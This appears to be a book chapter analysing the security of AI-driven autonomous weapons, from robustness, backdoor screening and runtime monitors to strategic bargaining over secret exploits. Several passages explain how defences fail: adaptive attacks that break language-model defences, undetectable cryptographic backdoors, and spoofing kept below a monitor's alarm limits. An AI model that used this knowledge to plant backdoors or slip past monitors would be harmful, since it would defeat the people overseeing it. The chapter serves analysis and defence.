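Training a network on pictures altered to fool it makes it much more resistant to attack, but not immune. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a leading result on a standard test that uses tiny pictures in ten categories. Their network recognised 93.7 per cent of untouched pictures and 73.7 per cent after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Without such training, accuracy under attack usually falls close to zero. They estimated that human accuracy on the altered pictures would level off near 90 per cent, because some no longer clearly showed the original object.

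That network had trained against the kind of change it then faced. A printed patch exceeds the limit on how much each pixel can change, so resistance to small changes doesn't reliably carry over to patches. Adversarial training with patches should help, though the trained detector may still fail against a patch of a different size or at a different angle.

A defence can also look strong because its inventors tested it against weak attacks. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 defences for language models. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Researchers had broken several image-recognition defences in much the same way in 2018. A weapon's developers should therefore trust a red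 team's results only if the team had a full description of the defence.

### Proofs of resistance

Certified robustness gives a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the recogniser's answer. In randomised smoothing, one of the main methods, software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the recogniser on them all and takes the most common answer. The noise masks a small deliberate change, so the change can't alter many of the answers.

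Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label would get a share *p* of the votes in the long run, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left, and is about 1.28 when *p* is 90 per cent. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

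With *σ* = 0.25 and 90 per cent of the votes, the limit is 0.32. A colour image 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 brightness values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by less than 0.001. A patch 20 pixels square that turns a black area white has a size of √(20 × 20 × 3), or about 35. That is more than a hundred times the limit, so the proof, though valid, doesn't cover the patch.

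Other methods certify resistance to patches directly. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, moves a mask around the image until it has covered every place where a patch could be, and compares the recogniser's answers. It guaranteed the right answer for 62 per cent of the ordinary photographs tested, against any single square patch covering up to 2 per cent of the image.

The size limit becomes a problem as a drone approaches its target. If the two-metre roof pattern from the aerial tests in the last chapter spans 36 pixels in a 640-by-640-pixel image, it covers 0.3 per cent of the image. At a quarter of the distance it covers about 5 per cent, and the guarantee no longer applies. Another limitation is that PatchCleanser classifies whole photographs, whereas a weapon has to find a small vehicle in a scene.

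### Screening for backdoors

Testers can screen a model for backdoors by searching for the trigger. For each label, software looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image. If a tiny patch is enough for "truck", while every other label needs a much bigger one, the model probably has a backdoor. The search can miss a trigger that is large and faint, or one that only changes how the model labels missile launchers. If testers have the training data, they can also look for groups of images that produce unusual activity inside the network.

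Suppose, as an invented example, that a screening method catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, only about 15 per cent of the flagged models have one. If a model passes, its chance of having a backdoor falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A real detection rate would apply only to backdoors like those in the trials, and an enemy can first test its own backdoor against published screening methods.

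Screening a model for backdoors can't guarantee in general that it has none. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to build a backdoor into a model using the kind of digital signature that protects software updates. The model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has no practical way to find an input that exposes the backdoor.

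This is a serious limit for an army that tests a supplier's model without seeing inside it. The backdoor would be awkward to use against a drone, however, because the signature has to reach the model exactly, and a camera picks up less detail from a painted mark as distance increases. An intruder who can alter the camera's data directly could insert the exact signature.

### Checking one sensor against another

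A drone can check its camera against an infrared sensor, or its satellite position against inertial sensors. These checks don't guarantee protection, and how much they help depends on what the software does when the readings differ.

Suppose a weapon has a camera and an infrared sensor. Each recognises a real tank 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a decoy for a tank 30 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A pattern on the tank's roof cuts the camera's recognition rate for real tanks to 30 per cent but doesn't affect the infrared sensor.

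| Chance of an attack on | Both sensors must report a tank | Either sensor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A plain tank | 81% | 99% |
| A tank with the roof pattern | 27% | 93% |
| A decoy | 9% | 51% |

If a weapon attacks only when both of its sensors detect a tank, the enemy can hide a tank by fooling one of them. If detection by either sensor is enough, hiding a tank is much harder because the enemy must fool both, but a decoy has to fool only one. Unless the sensors improve, a designer who protects the weapon better against one kind of deception exposes it more to the other.

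Real errors are rarely independent. Some kinds of smoke, for example, can hide a vehicle from both cameras and infrared sensors. The SABER attackers will have to face several sensors at once, so the exercises could provide better figures than these invented ones.

### Watching for trouble in flight

Runtime monitoring uses a separate program to check the weapon's behaviour while it operates. The monitor might raise an alarm if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, if a "tank" jumps 20 metres between two images, or if the scene looks unlike anything in the training data. Some of these checks are simple enough to guarantee. For example, a monitor can prevent any attack outside a marked area, regardless of the recogniser's output, unless its position data is unreliable or spoofed.

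An attacker who knows the alarm limits can stay below them. If a monitor ignores disagreements of up to 0.3 metres a second between the satellite signal and the inertial sensors, a spoofer can shift the position by 0.25 metres a second. After ten minutes, the drone is 150 metres off course without having triggered the alarm.

Tighter limits catch smaller attacks but also cause more false alarms. A monitor that checks 30 images a second makes 36,000 checks in a 20-minute flight. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor will raise three or four per flight on average. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, but this gives a brief attack more time to work. People can also learn to ignore frequent alarms, as operators did with the intrusion alarm that GAO found was always red.

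### Formally verified code and the HACMS helicopter

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases testers try, a proof covers every possible input, including those an attacker might invent.

DARPA tried this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One test machine was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt parts of its software around seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. A kernel controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices, and seL4 kept the flight software separate from less trusted programs, such as the one that ran the camera. Researchers had proved that seL4's code matched its specification.

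In 2015 a red team had six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting with access to one part of its computer system, but couldn't break into the flight controls. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected memory stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems but didn't make the flight unsafe, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

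These trials are good evidence that verified code can keep an intrusion from spreading, such as one that starts with a technician's memory stick. They don't show that the whole helicopter was unhackable, because the proofs covered only selected software and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A specification can also contain a mistake, and a program proved to match it will have the same mistake.

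The separation that protected the Little Bird is harder to preserve in an autonomous weapon. A camera program on the helicopter didn't need to steer, so the kernel could stop it from steering. A weapon's recogniser has to influence steering because it directs the weapon to a target. Verified code can ensure that only the approved recogniser does this and that it runs exactly as designed. But nobody can yet fully specify what a tank looks like, so the proof doesn't cover whether the recogniser identifies one correctly.

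### Stop or carry on

Detecting a problem helps only if the weapon then responds sensibly, and a designer has to choose its fallback mode before launch. If the weapon shuts down whenever it detects a possible problem, an enemy can disable it by causing one, but if it carries on, it may strike the wrong target.

In the earlier example, 100 drones without radio links choose the wrong object 5 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent when the enemy uses decoys. Suppose the enemy can make every drone's monitor raise an alarm.

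| What the enemy does | Drones that stop when in doubt | Drones that carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers alarms without misleading the recogniser | No strikes | 95 right, 5 wrong |
| Triggers alarms and puts out decoys | No strikes | 60 right, 40 wrong |

If drones stop whenever an alarm goes off, an enemy can halt them just by triggering the alarm, which costs less than using decoys. If the drones carry on despite the alarm, triggering it achieves nothing by itself, so the enemy has to buy decoys as well.

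Whether carrying on is worth the risk depends on what a wrong strike would hit. If a wrong strike does *h* times as much harm as a right strike does good, carrying on is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *h*/(1 + *h*). If the wrong target is an empty field or an inflatable tank, only the drone is wasted, so *h* is low and a 60 per cent chance may be enough. If it could be a bus, *h* might be 19 or more, and the chance would need to be over 95 per cent. The same drone might therefore sensibly carry on over open sea but stop over a city.

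There are options in between. A drone can circle until the doubt clears, but the enemy can keep up the interference until the drone runs out of fuel. It can ask an operator if the enemy isn't jamming the link. It can also limit itself to fixed targets whose positions a person entered before launch, which avoids many mistakes but makes it useless against moving vehicles.

Returning home can be unsafe for a drone that navigates by satellite, because an enemy can spoof the signals. The Iranian engineer said this happened to the RQ-170. A designer can reduce this weakness by having the drone use inertial sensors or stored images to find its way home instead.

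Some owners may want a drone that can't return to erase its memory or destroy itself, so that the enemy doesn't capture its recognition model. An enemy who can trigger this response when the drone could still return will destroy it without having to shoot it down.

### What the American and UN rules require

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It is meant to make failures that could cause unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive's list of possible causes of failure includes enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, alongside human error and mistakes in code. Under the directive, a successful hack is therefore a failure that developers should have tried to prevent.

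The directive also calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering. According to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon must be shown to work reliably under realistic conditions, and testing must account for an enemy that adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

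Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This reduces wrong strikes, but an enemy who can both confuse the weapon and jam its link to the operator may be able to stop it even when it follows the rule perfectly.

The bigger difficulty is showing that a weapon meets the testing requirement. In March 2025, two years after the directive took effect, Bastian stated in a slide presentation that the Pentagon had no process for operational red-teaming of AI, no proving ground for it and no proper guidelines for certifying the testers. A programme could still run ordinary cybersecurity tests and fly its weapon against jammers and decoys. But without a method for testing the AI against combined attacks, nobody could predict with much confidence how the weapon would cope with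 an adaptive enemy.

In 2019 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons, endorsed 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists could obtain the weapons. The principle isn't legally binding, doesn't require states to install the safeguards they consider, and sets no standard for testing.

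Setting a testing standard would be difficult even if states agreed to one. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise UN research which found that testing can't necessarily prepare a complex autonomous system for every data problem it may meet. Safeguards can also bring new risks, because backup systems make a weapon more complicated and operators who know about them may trust the weapon too readily. That is a reason to test the safeguards along with the weapon, since a monitor that nobody has attacked in testing could be the easiest part to fool.

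### How far the Pentagon follows its AI guidelines

Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's guidelines on "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how well the Pentagon follows them. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work in areas such as tools and testing. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

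GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles. Four hadn't identified operational risks. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other three didn't know whether anyone would. Such monitoring is one of the few defences that can detect an unfamiliar attack, so not knowing whether it will happen is worrying for any system that controls a weapon.

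The survey can't show how common these gaps are. GAO warned against generalising from its ten cases, and Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, which is probably an undercount. The cases included automatic target recognition, but most military AI doesn't select targets, so the survey is better evidence of uneven oversight than of unsafe weapons. The answers date from the summer of 2025, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

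Staffing is a clearer problem. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, also reports that the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve shared problems didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four of those parts said collaboration could have helped with difficulties they faced in that period.

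Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed the guidelines. It put more emphasis on speed and, according to GAO, clarified that Responsible AI means using models free from usage restrictions that may limit lawful military applications. Such restrictions were the issue in the dispute with Anthropic, and they have little to do with whether a model can withstand an attack. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still listed both recommendations as open in October.

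## What hackable weapons add to uncertainty in war

An army that tests its weapons can't be sure it has found every flaw an enemy knows about. SABER starts from the premise that nobody knows how much risk such flaws pose in real operations. Armies are buying the weapons anyway, so their leaders have to plan wars, fight them and negotiate to avoid them without knowing how big that risk is.

### Maschmeyer's argument

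In *Subverting Skynet* (2022), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that autonomous weapons could make armies deadlier and lower the costs of war, but are also open to what he calls subversion. Like any computer system, they behave according to rules and routines that inevitably contain flaws, and an enemy can use those flaws to make them do something unexpected. The effects range from weaker performance to weapons that attack their makers.

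He identifies three ways to subvert an autonomous weapon. An enemy can manipulate the algorithm while engineers are designing it, poison its training data, or alter the physical objects that the weapon has learned to respond to. None of these requires breaking into a weapon in service. Enemies can also use jamming, false satellite signals and ordinary intrusions, though his argument doesn't depend on them.

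Maschmeyer concludes that subversion creates "fundamental uncertainty" for strategic planners, commanders and soldiers. Planners decide years ahead how many drones and tanks to buy, and may learn of an exploit too late to change the mix. A commander has to decide whether to hold a riverbank with only a few infantry and rely on drones to stop the enemy's tanks. The infantry beneath those drones may hesitate to advance if they think the drones could mistake them for the enemy.

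Some evidence suggests that soldiers care about this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites a survey from almost a decade earlier of soldiers who call in air strikes. They preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. People flew those drones remotely, so soldiers might trust autonomous ones even less.

According to Maschmeyer, technical fixes are currently unavailable. That is still true of complete protection, since nobody can prove that a recogniser has no backdoor. But partial protection exists, such as the verified code that kept intruders out of the Little Bird's flight controls. Maschmeyer expects no technical fix, so he proposes two strategic remedies, counterintelligence and a force in which humans can defeat autonomous weapons that go rogue.

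### What the remedies cost

Counterintelligence means detecting, stopping and preventing an enemy's attempts at subversion. An army might vet the people who label the pictures used to train its weapons, watch for foreign spies who approach its suppliers, or break into the enemy's hacking units to learn which flaws those units know about. Such a break-in could reveal an exploit that testing had missed. But if the army finds no exploit in one unit's files, another unit may still have one.

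These precautions slow development. Suppose an army replaces several labelling contractors with one vetted team, which needs five months for work that used to take one month. Its recogniser will always be at least five months behind the enemy's latest camouflage. Suspicion can also do damage. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence until 1974, spent years hunting for a Soviet mole inside the agency. He never found one, but the hunt ruined the careers of loyal officers and hampered the CIA's work against the Soviet Union.

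The fighting strength an army gives up by keeping a human reserve is easier to estimate. Suppose an army has $300 million. An autonomous unit costs $1 million, and a crewed unit costs $3 million and fights as well as two autonomous ones. The army could buy 300 autonomous units. To be able to stop all its autonomous units, it needs one crewed unit for every two of them, so it can buy 120 autonomous and 60 crewed units. Together they are as strong as 240 autonomous units, a 20 per cent loss of strength. If the crewed units have to stay behind to guard against the autonomous ones, only the 120 autonomous units fight, and the loss is 60 per cent.

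Faster weapons would make the human reserve more expensive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) warns that as reaction times shrink, people who choose targets, or supervise a weapon that does, may become liabilities. Its example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that US Navy ships use as a last-moment defence. Someone too slow to supervise such a gun is also too slow to fire before it does, so a human reserve would have to rely on numbers, armour or position to win.

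An army does not need a force ready to defeat every autonomous weapon it owns in case one is hacked. A small drone with 20 minutes of battery can do limited harm to its owner, while an armed vehicle that can operate for days could do much more. If the most likely attack would only stop the drones, the army needs other weapons to take over their task rather than a force to defeat them.

Maschmeyer argues that both remedies give up some of the advantages that made the weapons attractive. He concludes that the strategic challenges of deploying them currently outweigh the opportunities, and advises caution. But whether the challenges outweigh the opportunities depends on the alternative. An army that loses a third of its piloted drones to jamming may reasonably accept the risk of a hidden flaw in autonomous drones if more of them get through.

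### Four kinds of doubt

Maschmeyer's "fundamental uncertainty" covers several separate doubts. None of them is entirely new.

| Doubt | An example from before autonomy | What autonomy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Will our weapons work? | American torpedoes that ran too deep in 1942 | An enemy may have caused the fault and may choose when it appears |
| Will the enemy's weapons work? | Guesses about how well an enemy maintained its tanks | A fleet that looks intact may be useless, or a software update may have improved it overnight |
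| Does our exploit still work? | Allied codebreakers shut out of U-boat messages in 1942 | Retraining may remove the weakness without either side knowing |
| Was that failure an attack? | Factory fires that might have been sabotage | A deceived recogniser may show no trace of the deception |

American submarine crews in the Second World War had good reason to doubt their Mark 14 torpedoes, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. Navy officials at first blamed the crews, and the Navy took until late 1943 to correct all the torpedo's main faults. But the torpedoes failed from the first patrols, so the evidence accumulated with every attack. An enemy with an exploit for drones, however, can leave them working normally until the battle that matters most, so the owner's good experience with them up to then is misleading.

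Autonomous weapons can also fail without any enemy action. Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list unanticipated escalation, weaker human oversight and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. This unreliability helps an attacker, because an owner who expects drones to struggle in their first snowfall may not suspect interference when they do.

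An attacker can lose an exploit when the enemy changes its systems, much as the Allied codebreakers lost access to U-boat messages in February 1942. The German navy had given its U-boats a cipher machine with a fourth rotor, and the Allies could not read the messages again until December. An army that retrains its recogniser to cope with snow might remove a weakness it never knew it had. The codebreakers knew at once that they had lost access, but an attacker whose exploit works only against drones in flight may not learn that it has stopped working until the drones arrive.

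The main change autonomy makes is in how these doubts combine. One flaw can affect every drone in a fleet, with nobody on board to notice it. If the owner can't tell an attack from a malfunction, they can't judge from one day's failures whether the drones will work the next day. The attacker has a similar problem, because if ten drones miss, the exploit may have worked or the drones may just have been poor.

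### Why a secret exploit can block a deal

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a standard work in political science, James Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, such as whether it has a secret exploit, and has reasons to lie about them.

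Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 1, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 in a war. A has a large drone fleet and thinks it would win with probability 0.7. It therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and will demand at least that much of the territory. B has an exploit that works on A's drones and puts A's chance of winning at only 0.4. B therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and will concede at most 0.5, so no division satisfies both.

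If they agreed that A's chance was 0.4, A would accept anything above 0.3 and B would still concede up to 0.5. Any split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.5 would do. In general, if A puts its own chance at *p*, B puts A's chance at *r*, and war costs each side *c*, a deal is possible only when

*p* − *r* ≤ 2*c*.

Here the two estimates differ by 0.3, which rules out a deal because the combined cost of war is only 0.2. Cheaper war, which Maschmeyer says is part of the promise of autonomous weapons, is dangerous because smaller disagreements can then prevent a deal. If the cost falls to 0.05 for each side, any disagreement larger than 0.1 rules one out.

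B could try to close the gap by telling A about the exploit, but A has no reason to believe the claim, since B would gain from making it even if it were false. B could prove it by bringing down a few of A's drones, but that would show A's engineers where to look. Once they fix the flaw, A's chance of winning goes back to 0.7 and A again demands at least 0.6. That leaves B with at most 0.4, less than the 0.5 that fighting with the secret intact is worth to B. B therefore keeps quiet, and the two go to war even though a split that gave A 0.45 would have been better for both.

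B can parade a new tank and still use it the next day, so a tank doesn't create this problem. Similarly, if an exploit relies on a flaw in a chip, or in software that A can replace only by opening every drone in storage, B can demonstrate the exploit and still have months to use it. B might also hold several exploits and give one up as proof. An exploit is most likely to prevent a deal when it is hard for B to replace and A can easily fix the flaw.

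### Does this make war likelier?

The example assumes that A never considers the possibility of an exploit. A sensible government would allow for one, and this changes the result.

Suppose A thinks there is a chance *q* that B has a working exploit, and makes one final demand that B can accept or fight over. Without an exploit, B would concede up to 0.8. With one, it would concede only 0.5. A can demand 0.5 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.8 and risk a war that would be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it. On average the higher demand brings A

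0.8 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q* = 0.8 − 0.5*q*,

which is better than 0.5 as long as *q* is below 0.6.

| Chance that B has an exploit | A's best demand | What A gets on average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

If A's estimate is correct, the risk of war rises with A's doubts about its drones, because A keeps gambling that B has no exploit. Once the doubt passes 60 per cent, A stops gambling and the risk disappears. In practice the change would be less abrupt, because real rivals can make more than one offer and there are more than two possible versions of B. Still, on this calculation, mild doubt about hacking may be more dangerous than either complete trust or deep suspicion.

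B's doubts about its own exploit make peace more likely. In the earlier case, where A suspects nothing, if B thinks the exploit has only an even chance of still working, it puts A's chance of winning at 0.55 and will concede up to 0.65. Since A demands at least 0.6, a deal is possible again. A deal becomes impossible only if B is more than two-thirds sure that the exploit still works.

The danger grows if both sides hold secrets. Suppose A also has an exploit, against B's air defences, and therefore puts its own chance of winning at 0.8. B doesn't know this and still puts A's chance at 0.4. The gap between their estimates is now 0.4, twice what the costs of war can offset, even though both estimates are reasonable given what each government knows.

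An exploit can also cause a war after it stops being secret. Suppose both sides know that B's exploit works today and that A will have a fix in a month. War is worth 0.5 to B now but only 0.2 after the fix. A can offer B a generous share today but can't guarantee that it won't demand more once its drones are safe. B may therefore prefer to fight now, even though both sides agree about who would win. A could make B less tempted to fight by handing over land that B can defend without the exploit.

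No known war began for either reason. The argument rests on a model, and testing it would require knowing about events that governments would keep secret for decades.

### First strikes

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that autonomous weapons are prone to proliferation and likely to increase crisis instability and the risk of escalation. Crisis instability is the pressure to attack because the other side might attack first. Speed is one source of this pressure. If two swarms can fight a battle in minutes, a government may fear losing its fleet before it can decide what to do. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist who wrote the 2026 article, identifies faster operations and reduced human control as the two features of autonomous weapons that could affect deterrence.

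Hackable weapons give armies another reason to attack first. Jacquelyn Schneider's *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019) argues that the digital technology that makes an army stronger also makes it more vulnerable. The more an army depends on that technology, the more its enemy gains by disabling it at the start of a war. The army knows this, so it has a reason to use its weapons while they still work.

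Suppose two equally strong armies dispute a prize worth 1, and each can disable part of the other's drone fleet, but only by surprise. Whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Striking first is therefore worth 0.55 to either side, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. Peace is stable in this example only if surprise raises a side's chance of winning by no more than the side loses by fighting. Here surprise raises the chance by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65, and the loss is only 0.1.

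Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. The same reasoning may apply to conventional forces. If an army could fight on with crewed tanks after losing its drones, its enemy would gain less from a surprise attack, and the army would have less reason to rush into one itself. Maschmeyer proposed such a human reserve as protection against rogue weapons, but it could also reduce the pressure to attack first in a crisis.

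### Trust in one's own weapons

Horowitz describes three stages in how people trust a new technology. At first, they expect too much of it and stop checking for mistakes. After some accidents, they trust it less than they should, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. He thinks AI is most dangerous to stability in the first stage, but acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet from nuclear forces, his main subject.

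In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people doing a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid performed worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. An operator with the same excessive trust in a weapon would be slow to notice that an enemy had tampered with it.

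Militaries can learn from experience how often an autonomous weapon has accidents, but not whether an enemy is saving an exploit to use against it. Horowitz distinguishes a computer system that works well unless someone hacks it from an algorithm that might also fail because of poor training data. An autonomous weapon can fail in both ways, but ordinary use reveals only the failures caused by poor training data.

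The opposing view is that doubt makes governments careful. Horowitz points out that militaries want their systems to work, that modern militaries test them strictly, and that leaders don't like to give up control over escalation. He says pessimists often assume that states will act against these obvious interests. He also suggests that a little too much distrust of a missile-warning system could be useful, because operators would keep checking it.

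The argument that distrust of weapons leads to restraint is a good one for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic and leaders know it. It is weaker for cheap drones. Many American weapons programmes have put off security assessments, and an army that is losing a war may field whatever it has. Distrust also doesn't always lead to restraint. A commander who thinks an enemy may soon disable his drones could keep them in storage or launch them all immediately.

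Governments could try to make accidents less dangerous by agreeing in advance how to handle them. Horowitz suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which used notifications and shared information to prevent naval misunderstandings. He notes that when software is involved, it is hard to show that an incident was an accident. If hackers sent a country's drone across a border, the government might have to release the drone's logs and code to prove its innocence, which would help the next attacker. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, but the pressure to strike first would be greatest in a crisis.

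### The attacker's trilemma

All of these dangers depend on attackers being able to disable weapons when they want to. Maschmeyer's earlier work gives reasons to doubt that. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that hacking depends on secretly exploiting someone else's system, and that this forces attackers to trade off three things:

- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect;
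- intensity, which combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches;
- control over the system and over what happens to it.

An attacker has to find a suitable flaw, exploit it without being noticed, gain control of the system, and keep that control until the effect occurs. Studying a complex system can take months, and an attacker who rushes makes more mistakes. Attacking more targets makes it more likely that a victim discovers the intrusion. Keeping tight control takes longer and usually means fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, number of targets and control.

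Two cases show how the creators of malware can lose control of it. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010. The Morris worm of 1988 was meant to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so fast that it disrupted much of the network.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine from 2013, which included five major disruptive cyber operations by a leading cyber power against a much weaker opponent. He reasoned that if hacking could be decisive anywhere, it should be there, but he found that it had limited utility. The evidence is useful, but it comes from one conflict, and the operations aimed at elections, sabotage and economic disruption rather than at disabling a fleet of weapons.

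His two papers are compatible, although he argues in one that subversion usually disappoints and in the other that it is dangerous enough to justify holding back autonomous weapons. In the earlier example of 100 drones, a 10 per cent chance that an exploit stops them all is too low for an attacker to base a war plan on, but high enough to worry a commander who has nothing else to defend a river with.

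Autonomous weapons may also be a better target than the systems Maschmeyer studied in 2021. His three avenues of 2022 involve different trade-offs.

| Avenue | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the algorithm during design | Slow, perhaps years before the war | Every weapon that runs the software | Poor once the weapon is in service, and an update may remove the change |
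| Poisoning the training data | Slow, and dependent on when the owner retrains | Every weapon that uses the trained model | Good timing if there is a visible trigger, but no certainty that it works |
| Altering physical objects | Days or weeks once a method exists | Only the objects altered | Good over where and when, poor over how the weapon reacts |

When drones run identical software, an attack can become more intense with less added risk of discovery. To reach 1,000 different companies, an intruder has to break into each one, and any of them may raise the alarm. A backdoor in one recognition model reaches 1,000 drones through a single intrusion, and nothing unusual happens until the trigger appears. This method is slow, however, because the intruder has to start years earlier and guess which enemy and which drones will matter.

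Healey objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the verdict that cyber operations have limited utility ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the trilemma applies in every strategic context because hacking always relies on secret exploitation. He adds that cyber operations tend to become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. This matters for weapons because the goals of an attack on a drone fleet in the middle of a war would be both important and urgent.

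### Timing an exploit to a battle

Suppose B plans to cross a river at dawn and wants A's drones to stop working as the first boats leave. If the drones fail a day early, A can bring up artillery, and if they fail an hour late, B will already have lost many of its boats. B can't rehearse on A's fleet without revealing the exploit, and the captured drones it practises on may run an older version of the software. If the code doesn't fit the target, B can't simply use more force, whereas an artillery crew that misses can adjust its aim and fire again.

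Russia has shown that a cyberattack can be timed well. About an hour before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled satellite modems on a network run by the American company Viasat, which the Ukrainian military also used. They could choose the hour because Russia decided when the invasion would start. They had much less control over the effects. The attack also cut off tens of thousands of modems elsewhere in Europe and the remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. How much it hampered Ukraine's forces is disputed, and Russia did not win the opening battle.

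A defender can't choose when to use an exploit and may have to use it on the day the enemy attacks, ready or not. That makes exploits more useful for starting wars than for stopping them. But a defender can prepare some deceptions well in advance. Decoys and painted vehicles work whenever the drones come, and nobody has to trigger them.

An exploit can also expire while its owner waits. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). On average, the flaws stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years after their initial discovery, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. If the risk of exposure is the same every day, the chance that a flaw with that average life survives for two years is

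*e*^(−2/6.9), or about 75 per cent.

That is above the two-thirds confidence that ruled out a deal in the bargaining example. After three years it falls to 65 per cent, just below that level. The attacker also has to allow for the chance that the exploit won't work as planned, so the real figure would drop below two-thirds sooner.

### Whether AI loosens the limits

AI loosens the limit on how fast an attack can be prepared. In Maschmeyer's account, much of the preparation time went to finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. The surge in flaws recorded in 2026 suggests that both sides can now find them much faster. A hacker with a copy of a drone's software might prepare an exploit in days that would once have taken months. This matters most to the country that was attacked, because it can't choose when the war starts.

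The limits on access and control have changed less. Someone still has to get code onto a drone that has no antenna, perhaps through a technician's laptop. AI can help write a convincing message to the technician, but it can't guarantee that the technician will plug in the laptop before the battle. It can simulate how a drone will react to malicious code, but the simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the drone. An attack that an AI prepared in a day can still go wrong in ways nobody anticipated, as the Morris worm did.

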